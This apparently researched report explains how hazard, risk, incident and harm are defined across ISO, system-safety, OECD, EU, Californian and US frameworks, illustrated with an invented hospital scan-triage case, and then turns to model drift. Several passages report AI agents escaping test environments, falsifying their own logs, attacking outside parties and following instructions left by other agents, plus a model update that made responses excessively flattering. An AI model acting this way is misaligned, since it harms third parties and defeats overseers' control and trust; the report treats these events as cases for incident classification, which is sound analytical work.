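# Classifying safety outcomes for systems that change after deployment

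## What hazard, risk, incident and harm mean

Safety engineers use the categories hazard, risk, incident and harm to describe how a product could injure people or has already done so. Roughly, a hazard is something that could do damage, risk measures how likely the damage is and how bad it would be, an incident is an occasion when something went wrong, and harm is the damage itself. Manufacturers use the categories to decide what to fix before a product goes on sale. Regulators and accident investigators use them to decide which events to count.

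Engineers developed this scheme mostly for machines that stay the same after leaving the factory. But developers retrain and update many AI systems, and users move them into new settings. Whether an old label still fits an event after such changes depends on how the label was defined, and the main authorities define even "hazard" differently.

### The chain from hazard to harm

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. The previous edition used the term "harmful event", which was presumably changed because such an event need not harm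 anybody.

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has the same definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation. ISO published the current edition, *Medical devices*, in 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025. Under these definitions, a hazard can lead through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, which sometimes results in harm. For example, high voltage inside a patient monitor is a hazard. If the casing cracks and a nurse reaches behind the monitor, the nurse is in a hazardous situation. The harm would be an electric shock, which may not happen.

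Jos van Vroonhoven led the working group behind the standard's 2019 edition. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, he stresses that one hazard may lead to several hazardous situations, depending on the events that follow it, and that each situation may result in a mild injury, a serious one or some other kind of damage. He asks manufacturers to assess each of these as a separate risk.

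### An invented example: software that orders head scans

A hypothetical hospital performs 10,000 head scans a year, of which 200 show bleeding inside the skull. Software scores each scan for signs of a bleed and puts the highest-scoring scans at the top of the radiologist's list, so that urgent cases are read first. It misses 5 per cent of the bleeds, or 10 a year, and leaves those scans in the ordinary queue, where the radiologist reads them later. Each year, one of these 10 delays leads to an injury that a prompt reading would have prevented.

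The harm is that injury. The hazardous situation is a patient with a bleed waiting in the ordinary queue, and it arises ten times a year. In nine of the ten cases, treatment still comes in time. These are near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

The hazard is harder to identify because, read literally, ISO's definition covers the software flaw, the wrong place in the queue and the delay, which are all potential sources of harm. ISO 14971 lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard, but the Johner Institute, a consultancy, objects in *Hazard and hazardous situation* that a wrong display harms nobody directly. Wrong information is one cause in a chain that may lead to a hazard later, so many companies use a narrower definition. For the hospital, the convenient choice of hazard is the software's tendency to rank a bleed as routine, because that is the part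 of the chain the manufacturer can change. The example leaves out false alarms, which would create another hazardous situation because a scan wrongly moved to the front delays everyone behind it.

### Risk, and its two probabilities

Risk, in Guide 51 and ISO 14971 alike, is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability has several ingredients. ISO/IEC list the exposure of people to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For medical devices a simpler split is available, which van Vroonhoven calls helpful but not mandatory:

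P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises. P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. At the hospital, counting per scan:

P1 = 10 / 10,000 = 0.001

P2 = 1 / 10 = 0.1

P = 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one injury in 10,000 scans

Multiplying by the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm (here 10,000 scans a year), gives back the one injury a year.

The probability depends on the unit used. Counted per bleed, P1 is 0.05 and P is 0.005, or one injury in 200 bleeds. This figure and the earlier one describe the same hospital, though one looks fifty times worse. Van Vroonhoven allows probabilities per use, per procedure, per device, per hour of use or within a population, depending on the device, so a probability means little without its unit.

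P2 is also easy to misjudge. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) lists a common confusion, the belief that a hazardous situation always leads to harm, which amounts to setting P2 at 1. A subtler mistake is to measure P2 on the wrong patients. If the software tends to miss small bleeds, and small bleeds do less damage during a delay, P2 has to be measured on the missed bleeds, because a figure for all bleeds would overstate the risk. The manufacturer has most influence over P1, through the software's miss rate, while P2 depends largely on how long the hospital's queue is and how many radiologists are on duty.

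ISO calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. Peter Ladkin's glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*, uses a more exact definition from 1711, when the mathematician Abraham De Moivre defined risk as an expected value, meaning the average amount of harm, weighted by probability. For the hospital that is one injury a year. Ladkin cautions that harm may come in kinds that no common unit covers, such as deaths, disabilities and damaged property, and risk is then a list with one entry for each kind. He also cautions that averages can mislead where rare, extreme events make up much of the danger. Instead of calculating an expected value, medical device makers often use a chart that sets bands of probability, from improbable to frequent, against bands of severity, from minor to fatal. Van Vroonhoven warns against entering only the worst case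 in the chart, because a milder harm that happens more often can carry the higher risk.

Whether one injury a year is acceptable is a separate judgment. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A hospital might accept the software's record if its radiologists missed urgent cases more often when they read scans in order of arrival.

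### Hazard as a state of the system

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer, uses "hazard" more narrowly. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she defines it as a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to an accident. For example, a release of toxic chemicals is a hazard, but it injures people only if the environment includes people nearby and wind blowing towards them.

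She objects to definitions like ISO's because nearly every state of a system has the potential to do harm. An aeroplane in the air could crash, but the designers of an air traffic control system cannot keep aeroplanes on the ground. They can keep two aircraft from coming closer than the minimum separation, so the hazard is the breach of that separation. Leveson and Thomas (2018) turn this into a test in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and must be something the designers want to prevent. Brake failure fails the test because it is the failure of one component, though it could cause a hazard. The objection is weaker against the ISO chain than it first seems, because that chain narrows the possibilities one step later, at the hazardous situation.

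At the hospital, a hazard in Leveson's sense would be "a patient with a bleed waits more than an hour for a reading". The software's misses are one cause, and an absent radiologist would be another. How the hazard is defined depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the software alone, the hazard becomes "the software ranks a bleed as routine", and the queue and the staff belong to the environment. Leveson concedes that the choice of boundary is arbitrary and recommends drawing it around what the designer can control.

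Ladkin found a gap in an earlier wording of her definition, in which a hazard together with conditions in the environment leads "inevitably" to an accident. He built a toy world of three parts, the first two belonging to the system and the third to the environment. Each part can step from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Only one part moves at a time, and every possible move is equally likely. The combination 1-2-3 counts as a loss. From 1-1-3, the next move produces either the loss or the harmless 2-1-3, with even odds. Because the loss is not inevitable, the system at 1-1 is not in a hazard state, even with the environment at its worst. The system can therefore have an accident without ever passing through a hazard state.

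In *Definitions and Terminology*, Ladkin defines a hazard as a phenomenon that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. This definition is easier to apply to software that errs by chance, because some patients are unharmed even when the software misses their bleeds.

### Hazard as an event

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, proposed definitions specific to AI. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It defines an AI hazard in the same words, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. The main distinction is that an incident involves actual harm and a hazard involves potential harm, as the OECD's companion article, *Name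 it to tame it*, also explains.

Besides injury and harm to property or the environment, their list of harms includes disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. If the hospital's software missed bleeds more often in one ethnic group, this could count as an AI incident even if every patient recovered. Leveson's category of loss is wider still, because it includes anything the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable to lose. The losses listed for one mission to the outer planets included failure to collect the scientific data.

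The same happenings at the hospital therefore carry different names.

| At the hospital | Engineering sense (ISO) | System-safety sense (Leveson) | OECD sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software tends to rank some bleeds as routine | Hazard | Cause of a hazard | AI hazard |
| A patient with a bleed waits too long in the ordinary queue | Hazardous situation | Hazard | AI hazard |
| The patient waits and comes to no harm | No separate term in Guide 51 | Incident | AI hazard (near miss) |
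| The delay injures the patient | Harm | Accident, or loss | AI incident |

The number of hazards the hospital had last year depends on the definition. A device manufacturer could count one, the software's tendency to miss bleeds. An engineer trained on Leveson's book might say that one hazard occurred ten times, and an official using Perset and Aranda's OECD paper would count at least nine hazards. The word "incident" causes more trouble, because the definitions conflict on whether an incident involves harm. In Leveson's usage it commonly means an event without a loss, so the hospital had nine incidents and one accident. Perset and Aranda require harm, so the hospital had one incident. Adding up incidents from two registers that each used one of these definitions would mix events that caused harm with events that did not.

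The overlap comes partly from grammar. Leveson accepts that an analyst may describe a hazard as either a condition (chemicals in the air) or an event (the release of chemicals), provided the analyst does so consistently. But she notes that if hazards are events, they become identical to incidents. The OECD definition admits both events and circumstances, and Perset and Aranda add that elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context can be hazards too, which brings back the engineering sense. Aviation has another usage, in which the hazard is the mountain in the aircraft's path. Translation adds to the confusion: a note in the electrotechnical vocabulary of IEC (2013) records that French uses "risque" for both "hazard" and "risk". It is simplest to use "hazard" alone for a potential source of harm and "OECD hazard" for an event.

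### Where near misses belong

A near miss is a hazardous situation that has arisen without leading to harm. The event whose probability is P1 has occurred, but the event whose probability is P2 has not. Leveson classifies near misses as incidents, while Perset and Aranda explicitly classify them as AI hazards, meaning events that could have led to an AI incident.

Applying the phrase "could have" requires judgement. If one of the ten missed bleeds was so small that no delay would have mattered, it is doubtful whether the patient had a near miss. Aviation has reduced the need for judgement by fixing a distance. Leveson reports that the designers of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most commercial aircraft, defined a near midair collision as a pair of controlled aircraft that violate the minimum separation standards. The hospital could similarly count every patient with a bleed who waits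 more than an hour. This would include some patients who were never in danger, but two people reading the same records would get the same count.

### Looking forward and looking back

Hazard and risk, in the engineering sense, concern what may happen, while incident and harm concern what has happened. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes eight basic steps in assessing a safety-critical system. Hazard analysis and risk assessment come at the start, design and development come fifth, and monitoring in use comes seventh. The hospital's supplier can identify the hazard and estimate the risk before the software ranks any scans, but nobody can identify an incident until one has happened. The OECD's term "AI hazard" does not fit this division, because it includes near misses that have already happened as well as flaws that have not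 yet affected anyone.

Harm and risk are different categories, so a count of harms is not a measurement of risk. Suppose the hospital's risk is one injury in 10,000 scans and each scan is independent. The hospital will then record no injuries in about 37 per cent of years and two or more in about 26 per cent, even if the software, patients and staff stay the same. The count of missed bleeds is a steadier signal. With 200 bleeds each year, the number missed will fall between 4 and 16 in about 97 years out of 100. This is a practical reason to record near misses, whatever name they are given in a register.

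Past events still affect the estimate. According to Van Vroonhoven, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information from devices in use and check it for previously unidentified hazards and for risks that are no longer acceptable. If the hospital found 30 missed bleeds in a year instead of 10, the supplier would have good reason to raise its estimate of P1, though this would not change what had happened to any of the 30 patients.

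## How an event is given a label

The label an event receives depends on the answers to five questions: did harm occur, what kind of harm was it, how severe was it, did the AI system cause it (or probably cause it), and does anyone have to report it? Definitions differ in which questions they include and how much evidence they require. As a result, an event can be an incident in a public database even though no reporting law covers it.

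The hypothetical hospital's software misses ten bleeds a year, and the delay injures one of the ten patients. Suppose the injury is a permanently weak arm.

### Whether harm occurred

The patient's medical record is the obvious evidence of harm. The OECD label depends on such evidence because the OECD defines an AI incident as requiring actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds the same requirement in most of those written for policy.

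Public databases include a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database, which takes reports from anyone, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The weak arm and at least some of the nine near misses would qualify. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors do not have to establish that it happened. The AIAAIC Repository also covers events that cause or potentially cause harm, but only if they become public, so it would exclude a missed bleed that the hospital kept to itself.

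This step fails when nobody is looking where the event occurs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. When the effects are spread thinly over many users, the developer may be unable to detect them without complaints from the people affected. Near misses are even harder to find. Other high-risk industries search for them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

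A search that finds no harm can also miss harm that appears later or is recorded elsewhere. If a patient whose reading was delayed moves away and develops weakness a month later, the hospital's records will still show a near miss. "No harm found", with the date of the search, is therefore a more accurate entry than "no harm".

### The kind of harm and its severity

Perset and Aranda's OECD paper has a stricter category, the serious AI incident, for events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights or of laws protecting certain rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

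The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a very similar list. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving the system, is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
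- serious harm to property or the environment

The item on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious". Read literally, a minor infringement counts, while a minor injury does not.

The weak arm is probably serious harm to health, and a two-day headache is not. The boundary is less clear for other kinds of harm. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents refers to how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. For environmental harm, the draft borrows the criterion of irreversible or long-lasting damage from existing EU directives. It takes time to establish whether damage is permanent, so the evidence for severity may arrive well after the event.

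American rules require medical device manufacturers to report events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under three headings: death, serious injury and malfunction. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. A malfunction is reportable even without an injury if the device failed to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. For malfunctions, the manufacturer therefore has to judge how severe the harm from a repeat would be.

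The malfunction category is a rather awkward fit for software that errs by chance. Suppose the hospital's software is specified to catch 95 per cent of bleeds. A single missed bleed is then within the specification, and the supplier could argue that nothing malfunctioned. A regulator could answer that the software was intended to flag that patient and did not. The EU draft seems closer to the regulator's view. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. To count as a serious incident in the EU, the missed bleed must also lead to one of the four outcomes.

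California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines a "critical safety incident" mostly by the harm caused, but includes one kind of deception that need not cause any. Death or bodily injury qualifies if it results from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The deception category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. New York has since adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act. An earlier version of that act required 100 deaths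 or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

Violations of rights need another kind of evidence, because often no single event shows them. If the hospital's software misses more bleeds in one ethnic group, each missed scan looks like any other, and only a comparison of miss rates reveals the difference. That comparison is unreliable when the numbers are small. If 50 of the year's 200 bleeds occur in that group and the software is equally accurate for every group, it will still miss five or more of the 50, at least double its usual rate, in about one year out of ten.

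People who agree on the facts of a harm may still classify it differently. The AI Incident Database therefore hosts several classification schemes. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Another labels each technical cause "known" or "potential" to show how confident the classifier is in assigning it. Sidhu and colleagues see some value in this variety, but note that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

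### Whether the system was a cause

The required causal link ranges from loose to fairly strict. The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated". The FDA's rules use the phrase "may have caused or contributed to". The OECD and EU definitions require that the system "directly or indirectly" lead to the harm. For reporting in the EU, a provider need not prove the link, because a reasonable likelihood is enough.

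An indirect link can be quite long. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the Commission's example of an incorrect medical analysis that does harm only after a doctor acts on it. Under the draft, this would still be reportable, as would a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment or a discriminatory selection procedure that puts qualified applicants at a disadvantage.

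For the weak arm, an investigator would need the software's score for the scan, the times at which the scan arrived and the radiologist read it, and a clinician's opinion on whether a prompt reading would have saved the arm. Whether the software contributed also depends on what the investigator compares the event with. If the hospital had never bought the software, the scan would still have waited in the ordinary queue, perhaps for slightly less time, so by that comparison the software hardly contributed. Compared with software that worked as intended, it caused the patient to lose the use of an arm. The Commission's medical example suggests the second comparison, since it begins with an incorrect analysis, but the record should state which comparison the investigator used.

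The evidence is harder to assemble for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through tools such as a web browser. An investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Public databases rarely hold any of this, because they depend on voluntary reports and published information. Rerunning the agent may not help either. Participants in a 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

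Even the developer may be unable to find which part of the system was responsible. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. A label requires only that the system led to the harm, but an investigator needs the system as it was at the time. The EU draft therefore forbids providers to alter a system during an investigation in a way that could affect the later analysis, unless they tell the authorities.

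Under a new US definition, an event's label also depends on who told the system to act. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance that three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for the most advanced AI. The guidance defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the event falls outside the category because its primary cause was not a loss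 of control.

This definition does not depend on harm, although harm may affect how severe the incident is. "Near miss" therefore has a different meaning here than at the hospital, which uses it for an error that could have injured somebody. NIST, NSA and CISA use it for an occurrence that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If an agent breaks through its restrictions and hurts nobody, the event is a near miss under the hospital's definition but an incident under the American agencies' definition.

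### Whether anyone has to report it

An event can meet a definition and still not be reportable, because the duty to report also depends on who supplies the system, what it is for and when the law takes effect.

The main duty in the EU AI Act falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between it and the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins give shorter limits of 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption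 of critical infrastructure. A provider may submit an incomplete report first if it supplies the rest later.

It is less clear when these periods start than how long they last. Suppose the hospital learns of the weak arm in March but connects it with the software only in June. An injury is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, so the hospital can say it was unaware of one before June. Taylor Wessing likewise describes the deadlines as running from when a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. On this reading, a provider could gain time by being slow to look for causes.

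The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 might settle such points, but it appears still to be a draft. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), still had only the draft at the end of May 2026. Mondaq's August 2026 round-up, *EU AI Act News*, lists new guidelines on high-risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on Article 73.

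The reporting duty in Article 73 probably doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Neither Mondaq nor National Law Review mentions Article 73 by name, so its postponement is an inference from the fact that it applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

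Even when the duty applies, it may not cover the weak arm. According to Latham & Watkins, in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, the draft limits Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights. Medical devices are likely to be such a sector, in which case the supplier would report the weak arm under the device rules and a higher miss rate in one ethnic group under the AI Act.

A separate duty already covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. American device manufacturers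 generally have 30 days, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

An event in July 2026 shows how uncertain this last step can be. OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official of California's emergency services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which may count as deception, but the law's category for deception also requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

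In the EU, the dispute was about whether the Act applies to such tests. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German report that draws on Euronews, specialists therefore thought the Act did not apply. A Commission official replied that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches of its own, came forward before the question was settled. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that both companies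 had briefed them before going public.

The other event involved a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with messages. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission, which confirmed the filing but did not name the provision that required it. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds that the known facts do not clearly fit any outcome listed in Article 3(49), since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious harm to property was hard to see. He suggests that companies have some freedom to report doubtful cases because, under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If he is right, serious incidents cannot be counted by counting the reports filed.

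Hennis also points out that the Code uses a category missing from the Act, near misses. Companies that sign the Code agree to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but they need not report them as serious incidents. In a GovAI policy brief of September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

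### One test event under every definition

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could solve a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents left the exercise and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI recorded 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

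| Definition | Label for the test event | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | OECD hazard | Harm was plausible, but AISI found none |
| OECD: serious AI incident | Does not qualify | AISI found no harm |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Near harm is enough |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incident | Potential harm is enough, and AISI made the event public |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Not a serious incident | None of the four outcomes followed |
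| EU Code of Practice | Probably a near miss | A serious outcome was possible |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Not a critical safety incident | Nobody was hurt, and the deception targeted outsiders rather than the developer |
| US medical device rules | Outside the rules | The agents were not medical devices |
| US control incident | Control incident | The agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed |

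The entry for SB 53 depends on whom the agents deceived. The law refers to deception of the frontier developer, but the agents' main target was a maintainer with no connection to the companies that built the models. The law's exception for tests would not obviously apply, because AISI had not designed the exercise to elicit deception.

The control incident is a closer fit. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, but the American definition includes the word "implicit", so a limit can exist without anyone having written it down. The definition does not settle how to treat the later agents that found and followed instructions left by an earlier one. If the earlier agent was an "adversarial source", the later agents' actions were instructed and do not count. Either way, the earlier agent's own actions are enough for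 the label.

AISI declared a security incident and wrote that it was treating the event as "a serious incident". It used the words in their everyday sense, so someone compiling EU statistics on serious incidents from press reports could easily count the event by mistake.

### Counting incidents

People who agree on a label may still disagree on how many incidents there were. Sidhu and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times, and how to count harm from one model that is spread over many people or deployments.

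AISI's event could be counted as one incident, as ten by run, or as nineteen by case. AISI chose one, explaining that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" because they clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The unit also affects any rate. Counted by run, the rate is 10 out of 122, or about 8 per cent. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent). The runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind. AISI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards, so none of these figures is a failure rate for products on sale, as the Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns.

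Anyone classifying the incident also has to choose its dates. The unsanctioned behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But material the agents had posted stayed online until AISI and GitHub, which hosted it, removed it. If an incident lasts until it can no longer hurt anybody, this one ended after the runs did.

Similarly, the hospital's ten missed bleeds could be counted as ten incidents or as one continuing fault. Counting ten shows how many patients were in danger, while counting one is more useful to the supplier, who has one flaw to repair. But a register that counted one would show a single entry whether the software missed ten bleeds or a thousand.

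Where a law has a numerical threshold, the method of counting can decide the label. If a model's bad advice contributed to serious injuries in 60 unconnected people, a lawyer could describe 60 small incidents, each below California's threshold of more than 50 victims in a "single incident". Another lawyer could describe one incident with 60 victims, which would meet the numerical threshold. A register can allow for either count by storing the actions, affected people and period separately, so that others can regroup them. The Eurasia Review piece proposes a similar short, shared record covering the agent's original assignment, the actions beyond it, the evidence for the classification and any effect on third parties.

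Events that involve several AI systems are also difficult to label. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's draft suits only failures with one system and one occurrence. Their examples include the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They also cite a cyberattack in which the attackers got Anthropic's model to carry out the work by dividing it into tasks that looked innocent individually.

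The wording of the law gives the objection some support. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", whereas the OECD definition covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". But the article's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to include a system that contributed to harm alongside others, so each provider might have to report its own part. One event would then produce several reports, or possibly none if every provider considered its part too small.

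A wider rule on causes would still not cover all of their examples. Higher fuel prices are not a death, a disruption of infrastructure or obviously serious harm to property, so the fuel case would probably not qualify even if the guidance covered harm caused by any number of systems. Fernández Ashman and colleagues recognise this and also ask the Commission to add cumulative and non-physical harms. They submitted their objections during the consultation, and the Commission has not yet issued its final guidance.

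## How a released system changes, and when it counts as a new one

The hospital's software could start missing more bleeds for at least five reasons. The supplier might update the model, or the software might keep learning from the scans it reads. The scans or the patients might change while the model stays the same. The hospital might give the software new tools, instructions or permissions, or the staff might change how they work with it. Each of these changes is visible to different people, and regulators review only some of them in advance.

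| Route of change | Example at the hospital | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Update by the developer | The supplier retrains the model | The supplier, and the hospital if the supplier tells it |
| Learning in use | The software adjusts itself to the radiologists' corrections | The supplier, if the software logs its own changes |
| Drift around an unchanged model | A new scanner produces grainier images | The hospital, though the supplier may not know |
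| New tools, instructions or permissions | The software may now remove scans from the urgent list | Whoever configures the software |
| Adaptation by users | Radiologists stop glancing through the ordinary queue | The staff, if they notice their own habits |

### Changes to the model

Many organisations use a model that runs on the developer's servers and request it by name. The developer can change what the name refers to without telling them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites an early study of this by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. They found large differences between the two months in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models.

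Such a comparison needs a baseline, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues therefore asked the same version the same questions again, and found disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. The paper also describes a more worrying result from a newer test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

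Measuring how often a model changes takes more than two snapshots. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 access points to hosted models, from 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. The researchers requested a single token (a word or part of one) each time and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the candidates, which can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. They reported a change only if the measured difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even with this strict threshold, they concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. But they had no list of true changes to check their results against, and the method cannot show whether a change made the answers worse.

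Smaller shifts may happen from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. After 25 days, the scores of Google's Gemini and several Anthropic models had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points. This was still less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points separating those models from others on a single day, so users could still infer something about a model's behaviour from its name, even though that behaviour could change.

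Some developers let customers "pin" a model so that they always get the same weights, but the model's behaviour can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) records such a change in a pinned model between June and August. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two veterinary questions. The software that delivers a model can also affect its behaviour, and customers cannot pin that software.

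*Auditing a Moving Target* uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers a model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind a name. In this report, both are developer's updates, and "drift" refers only to changes around a model that stays the same.

Software can also retrain itself while people use it, so copies at two hospitals could become different versions as they learn from different patients. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by an international forum of medical device regulators, recommends tracking how an adaptable device learns as well as how well it performs. Otherwise the device could gradually move away from the design that regulators approved. Regulators seem to have written about this kind of change more than researchers have measured it.

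### Drift around an unchanged model

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. They distinguish three types of drift. Let X be what the model receives, which at the hospital is a scan, and let y be the correct answer, which is whether the scan shows an urgent bleed. Each definition compares the probabilities in an old batch of data with those in a new one:

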